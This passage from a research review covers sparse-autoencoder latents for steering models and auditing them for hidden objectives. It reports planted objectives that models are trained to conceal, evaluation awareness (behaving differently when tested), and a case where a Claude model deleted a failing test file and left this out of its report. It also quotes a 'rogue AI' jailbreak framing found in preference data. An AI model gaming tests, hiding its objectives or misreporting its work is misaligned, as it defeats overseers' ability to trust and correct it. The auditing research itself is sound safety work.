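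The steering prompts had a different form from those used to find the modules, so the country and translation results don't depend on one wording. For verbs, replacing only the relation never worked when the target was a synonym, an antonym or a past tense. Steering towards "sink" produced "sought" and "slid", so the module for "sink" may have represented words beginning with S.

Modules for concrete concepts mostly began in the first layer, while modules for relations were concentrated in later layers. An SAE at one early layer might therefore contain a family of latents for China but little resembling "capital city".

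The four steps are also not fully automatic. The researchers chose which modules to use by hand, with different rules for different tasks. For countries, they kept only the latents that recurred across prompts, while for translations and verbs they first merged several modules. Published descriptions of the latents were of limited help. For example, none of the descriptions of latents in the modules found in prompts about Spain mentioned Spain.

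Removing a module sometimes damaged unrelated abilities. Removing the country modules lowered translation accuracy from 100% to 93% but left verb accuracy at 100%. Removing the verb modules lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%.

Deng and colleagues also repeated the country task using only the single latent whose removal changed the output most. Steering with it succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, 10 to 15 points below the full modules. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a group and its best member. But a module acts at many layers and the single latent at one, so the group's advantage could come from intervening repeatedly as much as from covering more of the concept. Comparing the module with the best latent at each layer would help separate the two explanations.

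The best group may also depend on which answer the model is going to give. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions and recorded which transcoder latents contributed to each answer. Two answers could have similar meanings but depend on different latents, or have different meanings but depend on similar latents. They therefore clustered the answers by both meaning and contributing latents, and used each cluster's typical pattern of contributions as a steering direction. A family found from one answer may miss other ways the model reaches the same conclusion.

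### The case for one well-chosen latent

SAE steering scored poorly on AxBench, a benchmark from early 2025. Models had to follow an instruction while working a given concept into the reply. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and its fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero. The SAE method steered with a single latent per concept, chosen by matching its published label to the concept.

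Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the benchmark had used the wrong latents because it relied on labels that described only when a latent fires. For example, one latent in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary", but steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at high ones. Another latent promoted the word "hair" without firing on it, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

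Their output score measures this effect directly. They first find the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours most. Then they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the score is approximately

S = (1 − r/V) · p

Each latent needs only one run of the model and no labelled examples. The table shows AxBench scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

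| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for each concept) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Single latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Single latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Single latents with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

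Much of the twofold to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe appeared when they reran the original experiment without filtering. Compared with that rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun may have scored higher than the original because of different sampled instructions or an inconsistent judge.

The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose latents scored badly, while the figures for prompting and LoRA cover all concepts. The result shows that some single latents steer well, but not that someone who starts with a concept will find one for it.

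*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the average score at every share of concepts kept. The paper's own filter uses a language model to judge each latent from descriptions of what activates it and how it affects the output. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, this filter scored 23.2% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than the output score. Filtering by output score therefore did about 6% worse than no filter, so its success on the larger model may not carry over to other settings.

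A different test of output effects seems to work better than the output score. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, amplify one latent and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes, in either direction. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared the average steering scores:

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
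|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in their table imply gains of 13% to 41%. They also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates the result.

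They also found that SAEs with easier-to-describe latents steered only slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.30), and that how much an SAE gained from selection had no clear relation to how easy its latents were to describe. A family of latents grouped by similar descriptions may therefore be easy to understand but still steer badly.

Labelled data can also identify good single latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A match scored well if the latent fired often on posts with the tag and rarely on others. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and used those latents to steer Gemma-2-9B towards the tagged topics.

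At several sites, single latents scored close to the LoRA score in AxBench but below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so it was often sufficient to choose a latent whose firing matched human labels well. Jørgensen and Hansen also used held-out replies to tune the steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench used one value for all. As in Arad and colleagues' test, the topics were ones for which the SAE happened to have a good latent.

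These results don't rule out steering with families, since Arad and colleagues studied only single latents and leave combinations as an open question. A researcher could also use both approaches, testing each member's effect on the output and dropping the inert ones before combining the rest. But the filtered scores show that a randomly chosen or badly labelled latent is too weak a baseline for judging a family. A family should outperform its best single member, selected with the same data and steered at the strength that works best for that member.

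### Directions made without an SAE

Steering with a family is closely related to the common alternative, which steers with the difference between the model's average activations on wanted and unwanted texts. Suppose the family includes every latent in the SAE, and each latent's weight is its average activation on wanted texts minus its average on unwanted ones. The combined vector is then the difference between the SAE's average reconstructions of the two sets. Apart from what the SAE fails to reconstruct, this equals the ordinary difference of averages. Choosing a smaller family removes some latents' contributions from that vector, which helps only if those contributions add more noise than signal.

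Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the filter often helps. On sentiment with Llama-2-7B, the best NIFS selection had a success rate of 67%, compared with 48% for a linear probe's direction and 45% for the difference of averages. But on knowledge conflicts with Gemma-2-2B, the difference of averages scored 60.3%, slightly above every SAE method with or without NIFS. The probe scored 42%, barely above the unsteered model's 41%.

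Prompting is harder to beat where it's an option. It had the best AxBench score at both layers by a wide margin, and the replies to AxBench that improved SAE steering didn't close the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that models are trained to follow prompts, so the comparison may seem unfair, but anyone who only wants a different output can still use a prompt. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful for research, where researchers can change a latent to test whether its label is right.

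## Detecting concepts and auditing models for hidden objectives

A family of latents can also work as a detector, which reads a model's activations without changing them. A developer might use one to flag toxic requests or to check whether a model has learned an unintended objective. Steering depends on what a latent does to the output, while for detection it matters more that the latents together fire on every form of the concept and on little else.

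### Reading several latents at once

If an SAE splits toxic language among three latents, one each for insults, threats and slurs, a detector has to combine their activations into a single score for each token.

Taking the maximum activation in a group of latents gives a token a high score if any one of them fires strongly, which suits sibling latents that rarely fire together. Summing the activations lets several weak ones count as much as one strong one. This suits latents that represent a concept jointly, but it also adds up their noise.

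If any activation above zero counts as a detection, the two methods flag exactly the same tokens. With a higher cutoff, the latents need to be on the same scale. If the insult latent typically reaches 40 and the threat latent only 4, a cutoff of 5 misses nearly every threat. Dividing each latent's activation by a high value it reaches on ordinary text avoids this problem.

With labelled examples, a researcher can train a small probe on the family F:

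score = b + Σ w_i z_i, summed over i in F

The probe can give a low weight to a latent that often fires wrongly and a negative weight to one that fires on lookalikes, such as news reports that quote an insult. But a probe trained on the raw activations with the same labels often does at least as well. The family's probe has only a few weights instead of thousands, so it may need fewer examples. The maximum and the sum need no training, which makes them more useful when labels are scarce.

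### What each sibling adds

Suppose 1% of tokens are toxic. The insult latent fires on 60% of these, the threat latent on 25% and the slur latent on 10%. Each latent also fires on 0.1% of non-toxic tokens. No two latents fire on the same token.

A million tokens then contain 10,000 toxic ones. The insult latent finds 6,000 of them, for a recall of 60%, and also fires on 990 harmless tokens. Its precision, the share of flagged tokens that really are toxic, is 6,000/6,990, or about 86%. All three latents together find 9,500 toxic tokens but fire on 2,970 harmless ones, so recall rises to 95% and precision falls to about 76%. Precision is much lower for a concept that is ten times rarer:

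| Latents | Recall | Precision, concept on 1% of tokens | Precision, concept on 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 60% | 86% | 38% |
| Insults and threats | 85% | 81% | 30% |
| Insults, threats and slurs | 95% | 76% | 24% |

The slur latent adds 1,000 correct detections and 990 false ones, so about half of the detections it adds are false. For the rarer concept, about 91% are false. A filter that blocks requests automatically might work better without this latent, but an auditor who checks every detection by hand would probably keep it.

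The family's precision also depends on whether the latents' false positives overlap. If all three latents fired wrongly on the same 990 tokens, the family's precision would be about 91%, higher than that of the insult latent alone.

False alarms become more likely as texts get longer. If the errors are spread evenly, the insult latent has a 39% chance of firing at least once in a harmless text of 500 tokens, and the family a 78% chance. Averaging the scores or requiring several detections is therefore a better way to classify whole texts than flagging a text for a single token.

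Choosing the siblings is harder in a real dictionary. When Ronge and colleagues repeated some of the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments with open SAEs for Llama 3.1, they had difficulty telling thematically similar latents apart. A family detector can include all the similar latents instead of just one, but any that don't belong will add false alarms without adding recall. Absorption can also leave part of the concept in a latent whose label doesn't mention it.

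### A planted objective and the search for its cause

Detecting a concept requires knowing which concept to look for, but an auditor often has to work that out. To test this kind of auditing, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

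According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model first learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. They included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor's task is to trace symptoms such as the chocolate to their cause, which is that the model exploits what it has learned about reward models.

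Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Audits of this kind have used SAEs, which can work like a search engine. The auditor looks up the latents that fire on a suspicious answer, then reads the texts that activate each one most strongly. If the SAE and the model were trained on the same data, those texts may include the documents about the Oxford study.

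In Anthropic's follow-up project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent took on the same challenge. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed with one whose training data left out the fictional study. The agent's success is therefore weak evidence that latents reveal a model's objectives, because the SAE may mainly have been a complicated way to search the training data. In later runs, agents that could search only the pretraining documents often searched for something like "reward model" and found the study almost immediately.

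Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a new agent and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably help the agent find the cause, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. The SAE evidence came from single latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, and no latent clearly represented reward-model bias.

Grouping the latents probably wouldn't have solved this problem. A latent for chocolate and a latent for medical advice are unlikely to share a direction or fire in the same texts. They are connected by the hidden objective behind both behaviors, and none of the usual grouping methods measures that connection.

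### Coherent clusters in AuditBench

AuditBench tests tools on many more planted behaviours. For each of 14 behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of two ways to teach the behaviour and two ways to train the model not to confess. They taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations per model for each tool.

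Their SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and took the 50 most active latents at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed latents whose labels described only grammar or other low-level patterns, then scored how well the remaining latents at each token fitted a common theme. The tool discarded tokens that scored below 0.4. The agent therefore received a cluster of latents for each remaining token, rather than families of latents found across many texts. Sibling latents that never fire on the same token could not appear in the same cluster.

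Sheshadri and colleagues chose the cutoff by trying values from 0 to 1 on 12 of the models. The output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour most often at a cutoff of 0.4. Lower cutoffs let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too much evidence. This somewhat supports the idea that latents are more informative when they agree with one another.

Even with the filter, SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't use activations. That tool had a second model write many different text openings, which the audited model then continued.

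SAEs did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 investigations by conversation alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE. Latents related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Other tools did better on this model. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words, succeeded 14 times, and the tool that wrote text openings succeeded 15 times. The researchers used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so the result may slightly overstate how much the SAE helps.

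Finding the right latents wasn't always enough to detect a hidden behaviour. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The agent saw an SAE latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good lead, but it asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Larger or better families of latents wouldn't fix this, since the agent already had the relevant evidence.

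The SAE came from a public collection for the original Llama model, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not retrain it after planting the behaviours. It could therefore reveal a planted behaviour only through concepts it had already learned. AI regulation is a common topic with its own latents, but a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers is much more specific, and neither the SAE nor any other activation-based tool helped the agent find it. The 50 general prompts may also not have triggered this habit.

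### Latents that other models lack

A hidden objective should be easier to find if an auditor first removes everything the model shares with other models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary of 65,536 latents on four reference models at once. Each latent has one activation value shared by all four models but a separate decoder direction for each.

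To audit a new model, they keep this dictionary fixed and fit only a decoder D for the new model, so that Dz comes as close as possible to its activations h. They then train a small SAE on the remainder:

r = h − Dz

The latents of this small SAE represent whatever the shared dictionary failed to reconstruct.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B: promoting a made-up dessert brand, defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and working the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. They ranked latents by how much more active each was on transcripts that showed an objective than on transcripts that didn't. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three random seeds per model). On Mistral, the best matching latent had an average rank of 12 in an ordinary SAE and 9 in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on Mistral and one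 other model.

The evidence here was a single latent. The test was also easier than a real audit, because ranking the latents required transcripts in which the model already displayed the objective. Someone must therefore discover the behaviour before the method can show which latent is associated with it.

The comparison also favoured the small SAE. Both SAEs had 4,096 latents, but Wu and Che trained the small one on a few hundred transcripts, many of them full of the planted objective, while the ordinary one was trained on 400 million tokens. Most of that text must have been about other things, which would leave few latents for a dessert brand. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would show how much the shared dictionary contributes. The ordinary SAE's top six latents also separated the two sets of transcripts about as well as the small SAE's, with a median activation ratio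 of 9.7, compared with 8.5 for the small SAE.

To suppress the objectives, Wu and Che added up the decoder directions of the six top-ranked latents, weighted by average activation, and subtracted the result while the model wrote. The share of answers that showed the planted objective fell from 100% to 58.8% at a strength of 14, to 5% at 15 and to zero at 16. Control answers never showed the objective before or during the intervention, so their results don't rule out damage to the text. Wu and Che note that such interventions can make answers generic, and recommend suppression for diagnosis rather than as a fix.

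#### The political cluster in Qwen

The same paper describes a cluster of latents for political framing that Wu and Che found in Qwen without planting anything. The latents responded to topics such as emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights.

Wu and Che compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones about institutions, ranked the latents by the difference in activation, and used the top six. Despite the name, they describe no clustering algorithm. They also don't check whether the six latents have anything in common beyond activating on political text, so "ranked list" would be a more accurate description.

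Suppressing all six latents lowered the rate at which Qwen declined to discuss political topics from 100% to 64%. The share of answers on social issues that emphasised law and order fell from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 control prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and weather hardly changed, which suggests that the intervention didn't damage the model in general. Suppressing matched random groups of latents would better test whether these six in particular matter, and suppressing each of the six separately would show whether the effect needs all of them.

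The finding also depends on the choice of the four reference models. Wu and Che point out that reference models trained more like Qwen might share the same framing, which would then disappear from the remainder. For the same reason, the method would miss an objective that every reference model shared.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic used latents to audit its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published the audit in the model's system card (2025), a report on safety tests. The audit concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, the test may overstate how safely it will behave in use.

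Anthropic trained an SAE on an intermediate version of the model and compared how active its latents were in an early version and the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, four latents of interest had become more active. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers added six more less systematically, for example by looking at which latents fired when the model said it was in a test. These included latents for fantasy, illusions, and living in a simulation or dream.

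Anthropic inhibited these ten hand-picked latents one at a time by steering against each decoder direction, with all the directions scaled to the same length. It did the same with four vectors made from pairs of prompts, such as a statement that a scenario is fictional and one that it is real.

Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of 100 scenarios and misbehaved in none. Inhibiting any of the latents or vectors made it mention testing less often. The rate of misbehaviour stayed at zero for some, rose to between 1% and 5% for others, and reached 8% to 9% at most. Inhibiting ten random latents at the same strength caused no misbehaviour and reduced mentions of testing by less.

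The results with random latents make it unlikely that an arbitrary intervention of this size would have produced the 8% to 9%. The lowest rates are less certain, since 1% is a single scenario. The effect also depended on the test. Inhibition led to misbehaviour in at most a few of the 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of the scenarios about financial crime.

Anthropic suggests that some of the ten latents may relate to saying that a scenario is a test and others to recognising this internally. If so, combining them into one family would have hidden a useful distinction. But the experiment doesn't show that the latents with no effect on behaviour are irrelevant, because the others may have compensated for them. Inhibiting the whole group would have tested this.

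The audit came closest to using a family of latents with a classifier that summed the four latents whose activity had grown. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens. The sum was modestly higher in responses that mentioned testing. Among responses that didn't mention it, the sum predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance. Both results were weaker when Anthropic used only the prompt text. The four latents therefore explain a small part of why the model's behaviour varies between scenarios.

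#### Later system cards

Anthropic (2026) inhibited three vectors in Claude Mythos Preview, made from pairs of prompts instead of SAE latents. The vectors represented awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and a tendency to behave differently when observed. As controls, Anthropic used vectors from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. Inhibiting the three vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests from users.

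Latents were still used for monitoring. According to *Section 4b*, a set of published notes on this system card, an automated pipeline picked out SAE latents for concepts like reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, then used them to flag transcripts sampled during training. The trade-off between recall and false alarms applies directly to this detection task.

Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of evaluation awareness in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, also from 2026. It found that rates were still significant and that the model did not always mention its awareness.

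### When no latent fires

In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, none of the latents that changed during training related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic treated this as mildly reassuring but warned that it didn't conclusively rule out deception.

In one case from the Mythos Preview audit, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. Anthropic found that a latent for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, as did latents for potentially harmful or illegal acts. It found no latent for awareness of being graded, but a different tool that describes activations in words mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens. Anthropic trusted these descriptions because they were so persistent, and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned the concept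 of being graded.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain hidden objective, and tests the model on a text where the objective would appear once. A single latent would detect it 60% of the time and a family of latents 95% of the time, with no false alarms in either case. If nothing fires, the auditor's estimate should fall to about 9% with the single latent and about 1% with the family.

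These figures assume that the dictionary has latents for the objective. If the chance of that is only 50%, finding that no latent in the family activates lowers the estimate only to 12%. Adding sibling latents helps when the dictionary has split a concept, but it can't recover a concept that the dictionary never learned. The SAE without a latent for reward-model bias had this limitation.

An auditor can measure the gap by planting known examples of the concept in the test texts and counting how many the family detects. This is harder for a hidden objective than for toxic language, because the auditor may not know what an example would look like.

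### Turning activations into text

Some tools use a language model trained to describe activations in words, so unlike the SAE tool, they do not need a concept to have its own latent. One such tool, an activation oracle, answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model recognises that it is being tested. In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the strongest of the tools that use activations, and beat ordinary conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours.

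However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of a question shifted their activation oracles' scores by about 10%. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. When asked why a model had responded in a certain way to a question about electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

Natural language autoencoders work without questions. A language model called the verbalizer turns an activation h into a text t, and another called the reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

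‖h − R(t)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. An ordinary SAE also has to rebuild h from a description, but its description is a list of latents and their strengths. The verbalizer can combine ideas in a sentence, so it can describe a concept that would need several latents or has none.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the model that exploits reward models. They trained the verbalizer and an SAE at the same layer, using only general text for both. Agents with the verbalizer could find the cause of the model's behaviour even without access to its training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the verbalizer described this as an example of known reward-model biases. This description linked the model's habits, which single latents had failed to do.

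The verbalizer had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model. It had already learned from the documents about the Oxford study, though its later training text didn't include them. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. An SAE could benefit from this too, but only if it had a latent for the right concept.

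The choice of layer still mattered. Verbalizers trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific habits but never reward models. The verbalizer didn't help the agents when they could search only the pretraining documents, which included those about the study. It raised their success rate when they could also search the later training data, probably because they then spent most of their searches on that data.

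A verbalizer can also make false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often right than specific details, and that claims repeated across nearby tokens were more reliable. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes. SAE latents can have misleading labels, but their activation values come from a simple calculation that is less likely to introduce made-up content.

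Another reason to keep using latents is that they take less compute than verbalizers. A verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. SAEs and linear probes take little enough compute that they might run throughout training. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. On one evaluation, this caught fewer cases than reading the model's output, probably because the sample often missed the short passage where the model mentioned the test.

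Researchers can also use the two methods to check each other. In one case, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced the latents that contributed to the reply. They found that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and that it outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92.

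## Auditing training data with clusters of latents

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues audit training data instead of a trained model. They use clusters of latents because single latents were too narrow. The clusters revealed several behaviours that nobody had thought to test for. Preventing those behaviours was much harder than finding them, and most of the attempts didn't use clusters.

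### What preference data teaches

Preference data consists of prompts with two answers each, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that made the preference dataset Dolci, describes these choices as a combined signal about which behaviours to strengthen and which to suppress. Dolci has about 260,000 pairs of answers. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

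L = −log σ(βM)

Here M is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than of the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends on which answer was chosen but not on the reason for the choice. If chosen answers tend to contain more bold text than rejected ones, a model can lower its loss by using more bold text.

Part of Dolci pairs a chosen answer from a stronger model with a rejected answer from a weaker one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that data from a single pair of models contains systematic signals besides the intended preference. Dolci mixes several sources, so it may be less affected, but any consistent quirk of the stronger model could still end up in the data.

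### Starting from a concept

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to predict which behaviours DPO would strengthen in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already undergone ordinary fine-tuning. They used the 814 co-activation clusters described earlier, which came from the SAE's own training text, so the preference labels did not influence them.

Their feature-conditioned pipeline starts from these clusters and looks for the parts of the dataset that reward or penalise each one:

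1. For each pair of answers, measure the share of tokens on which each latent fires in the chosen answer (c) and in the rejected answer (r). Add up c + r over all the latents in a cluster. This gives the pair a score for that cluster's concept, whichever answer contains it.
2. Group pairs that have similar scores across all 814 clusters. Bhalla and colleagues set aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity and sorted the rest into 512 topics, with a median of 401 pairs.
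3. For each pair and cluster, count the latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in the chosen answer only. Subtract the number that do so in the rejected answer only, and divide by the size of the cluster. The result, u, lies between −1 and 1.
4. For each topic and cluster, subtract the average u outside the topic from the average inside it.
5. Repeat step 4 on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows of the dataset separately. Keep the combination of topic and cluster only if both differences have the same sign, and rank it by the smaller of the two.

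Suppose a cluster has ten refusal latents, and a prompt asks for something dangerous. Six pass the 1% threshold only in the rejected answer and one passes it only in the chosen answer, so u = (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If u averages −0.4 on dangerous requests and 0 elsewhere, the auditor would expect DPO to make the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

In step 2, the researchers deliberately grouped pairs without regard to which answer was preferred. Grouping them by the difference between the two answers would by itself have produced large differences in every group.

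Step 4 removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer, but not differences in length that are specific to one topic. The average latent in this SAE fires on about 0.2% of tokens. If its firings were spread evenly, it would have about a 10% chance of passing the 1% mark in a 50-token answer, which takes one firing, and less than a 0.1% chance in a 500-token answer, which takes six. Where the rejected answers are one-line refusals, some clusters may therefore lean towards the rejected side only because those answers are short.

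The check in step 5 is also weak, because pure noise has the same sign in both halves about half the time. There are 416,768 combinations of topic and cluster, so roughly 208,000 would pass even if the dataset contained no pattern. Ranking by the smaller of the two effects provides most of the protection against false patterns, but it can't rule out a pattern caused by many near-copies of one prompt, because copies can land in both halves.

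### Starting from a prompt

More refusals across a dataset could be good or bad, depending on which prompts are refused. The prompt-conditioned pipeline therefore searches for links between types of prompts and changes in the answers.

Bhalla and colleagues made new clusters for the audit instead of reusing the 814. They grouped latents by the prompts on which they fire, and separately by how their activity changes from the rejected answer to the chosen one. For each prompt cluster, they took the pairs whose prompts activated it most strongly and compared the average change in each response cluster with its average in the rest of the dataset. A high-ranking result might be that chosen answers flatter the user more when the prompt is about physics.

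The response clusters depend on the dataset, so a cluster found in one dataset might not appear in another. For example, latents for compliments and for bold text have unrelated meanings, but they would probably end up in the same cluster if the chosen answers tended to add both. Such a cluster may be useful for predicting what a model will learn from that dataset.

### How well the predictions held up

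To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO. They had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after training, and measured how much each cluster's activity changed. The feature-conditioned predictions explained 90% of the variance in these changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-conditioned ones explained 58%. They had expected the prompt-conditioned predictions to do worse, because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

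An R² of 0.9 is strong evidence that the method can predict changes on prompts like those in the training data. It is weaker evidence that clusters are a better unit than single latents, because the study reports no comparable R² for single latents. Both the predictions and the measured changes came from the same SAE, so neither would include a behaviour that the SAE can't represent.

*Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, argues that the method has an advantage over having a language model read the dataset, because the language model would have to guess what training will teach. The study doesn't test this claim either, and Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product.

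Single latents can also describe preference data. *What's in My Human Feedback?* uses an SAE to find consistent differences between two answers, then estimates how each difference relates to which answer won. One example output is a 15% higher win rate for answers with emojis.

### An illustration of testing fewer units

Clusters have a statistical advantage because there are fewer of them to test. The following calculation is an illustration and not something the study did. Suppose an auditor tests every unit for a difference between chosen and rejected answers, and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. A standard correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests:

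| Unit | Tests | Error rate allowed per test | Size of effect needed, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 65,536 | 0.00000076 | 4.9 |
| Clusters | 814 | 0.000061 | 4.0 |

Testing 80 times fewer units lowers the threshold by only about a fifth. If the auditor tests every unit in each of the 512 topics, the same reduction lowers it from 6.0 to 5.3.

Averaging over a cluster can detect a shift that is too small to detect in any single latent, but it can also hide a shift confined to one latent. Suppose each of ten latents shifts by 1.5 standard errors, and none passes the significance threshold alone. If their noise is independent, their average shifts by 1.5 × √10 = 4.7 standard errors and passes. But if only one of the ten shifts, by 5 standard errors, it passes alone, while the average shifts by just 1.6 and fails.

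Averaging the latents helps less if they share noise, which is likely when they were grouped because they fire in the same texts. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the average in the first case would shift by only 2.0 standard errors and would also fail.

The real data also violate the assumption that the pairs of answers are independent. Goodfire warns in its public viewer for the Dolci results that the standardised scores are useful for ranking but are not literal p-values.

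### Compliance with unsafe requests

The most serious problem the feature-conditioned pipeline found in Dolci was a set of pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. Many of these requests use a fictional setting as an excuse. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a drug dealer. The chosen answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

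DPO on Dolci raised Llama's rate of harmful responses on safety benchmarks from 15.7% to 21.7%, while its accuracy on reasoning tests rose from 40.4% to 43.4%. Ai2 also attributes part of the safety regression in its Olmo model to preference pairs like these.

Bhalla and colleagues fixed the problem without clusters. They scored each answer for how strongly it expressed refusal, using a difference of averages between harmful and benign prompts. When they dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored highest relative to the chosen one, the rate of harmful responses after DPO was 15.6%, about the same as before.

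Reward shaping keeps every pair but changes the loss:

L = −log σ(βM + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and λ is negative. If the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses, the added term is positive, which lowers the loss, so the model learns little from that pair. If the chosen answer refuses, the term is negative and training pushes harder towards refusal.

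The best setting cut harmful responses to 4.0%, but the model then complied with only 84.4% of harmless requests on one benchmark, compared with 98.8% after ordinary DPO.

Other projects have traced a behaviour to its training data without using latents. Goodfire used a probe to trace harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model, to particular preference pairs. Retraining without those pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and retraining with their chosen and rejected labels swapped reduced it by 78%.

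*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the paper on that project, also looks for behaviours that nobody specified in advance. It measures how similar each training example's vector is to the change in the model's behaviour on each test prompt, then clusters the similarities. The clusters included formatting changes, verbosity and contaminated examples. A drawback is that the model must be trained first, because the method relies on the change in behaviour that training produces.

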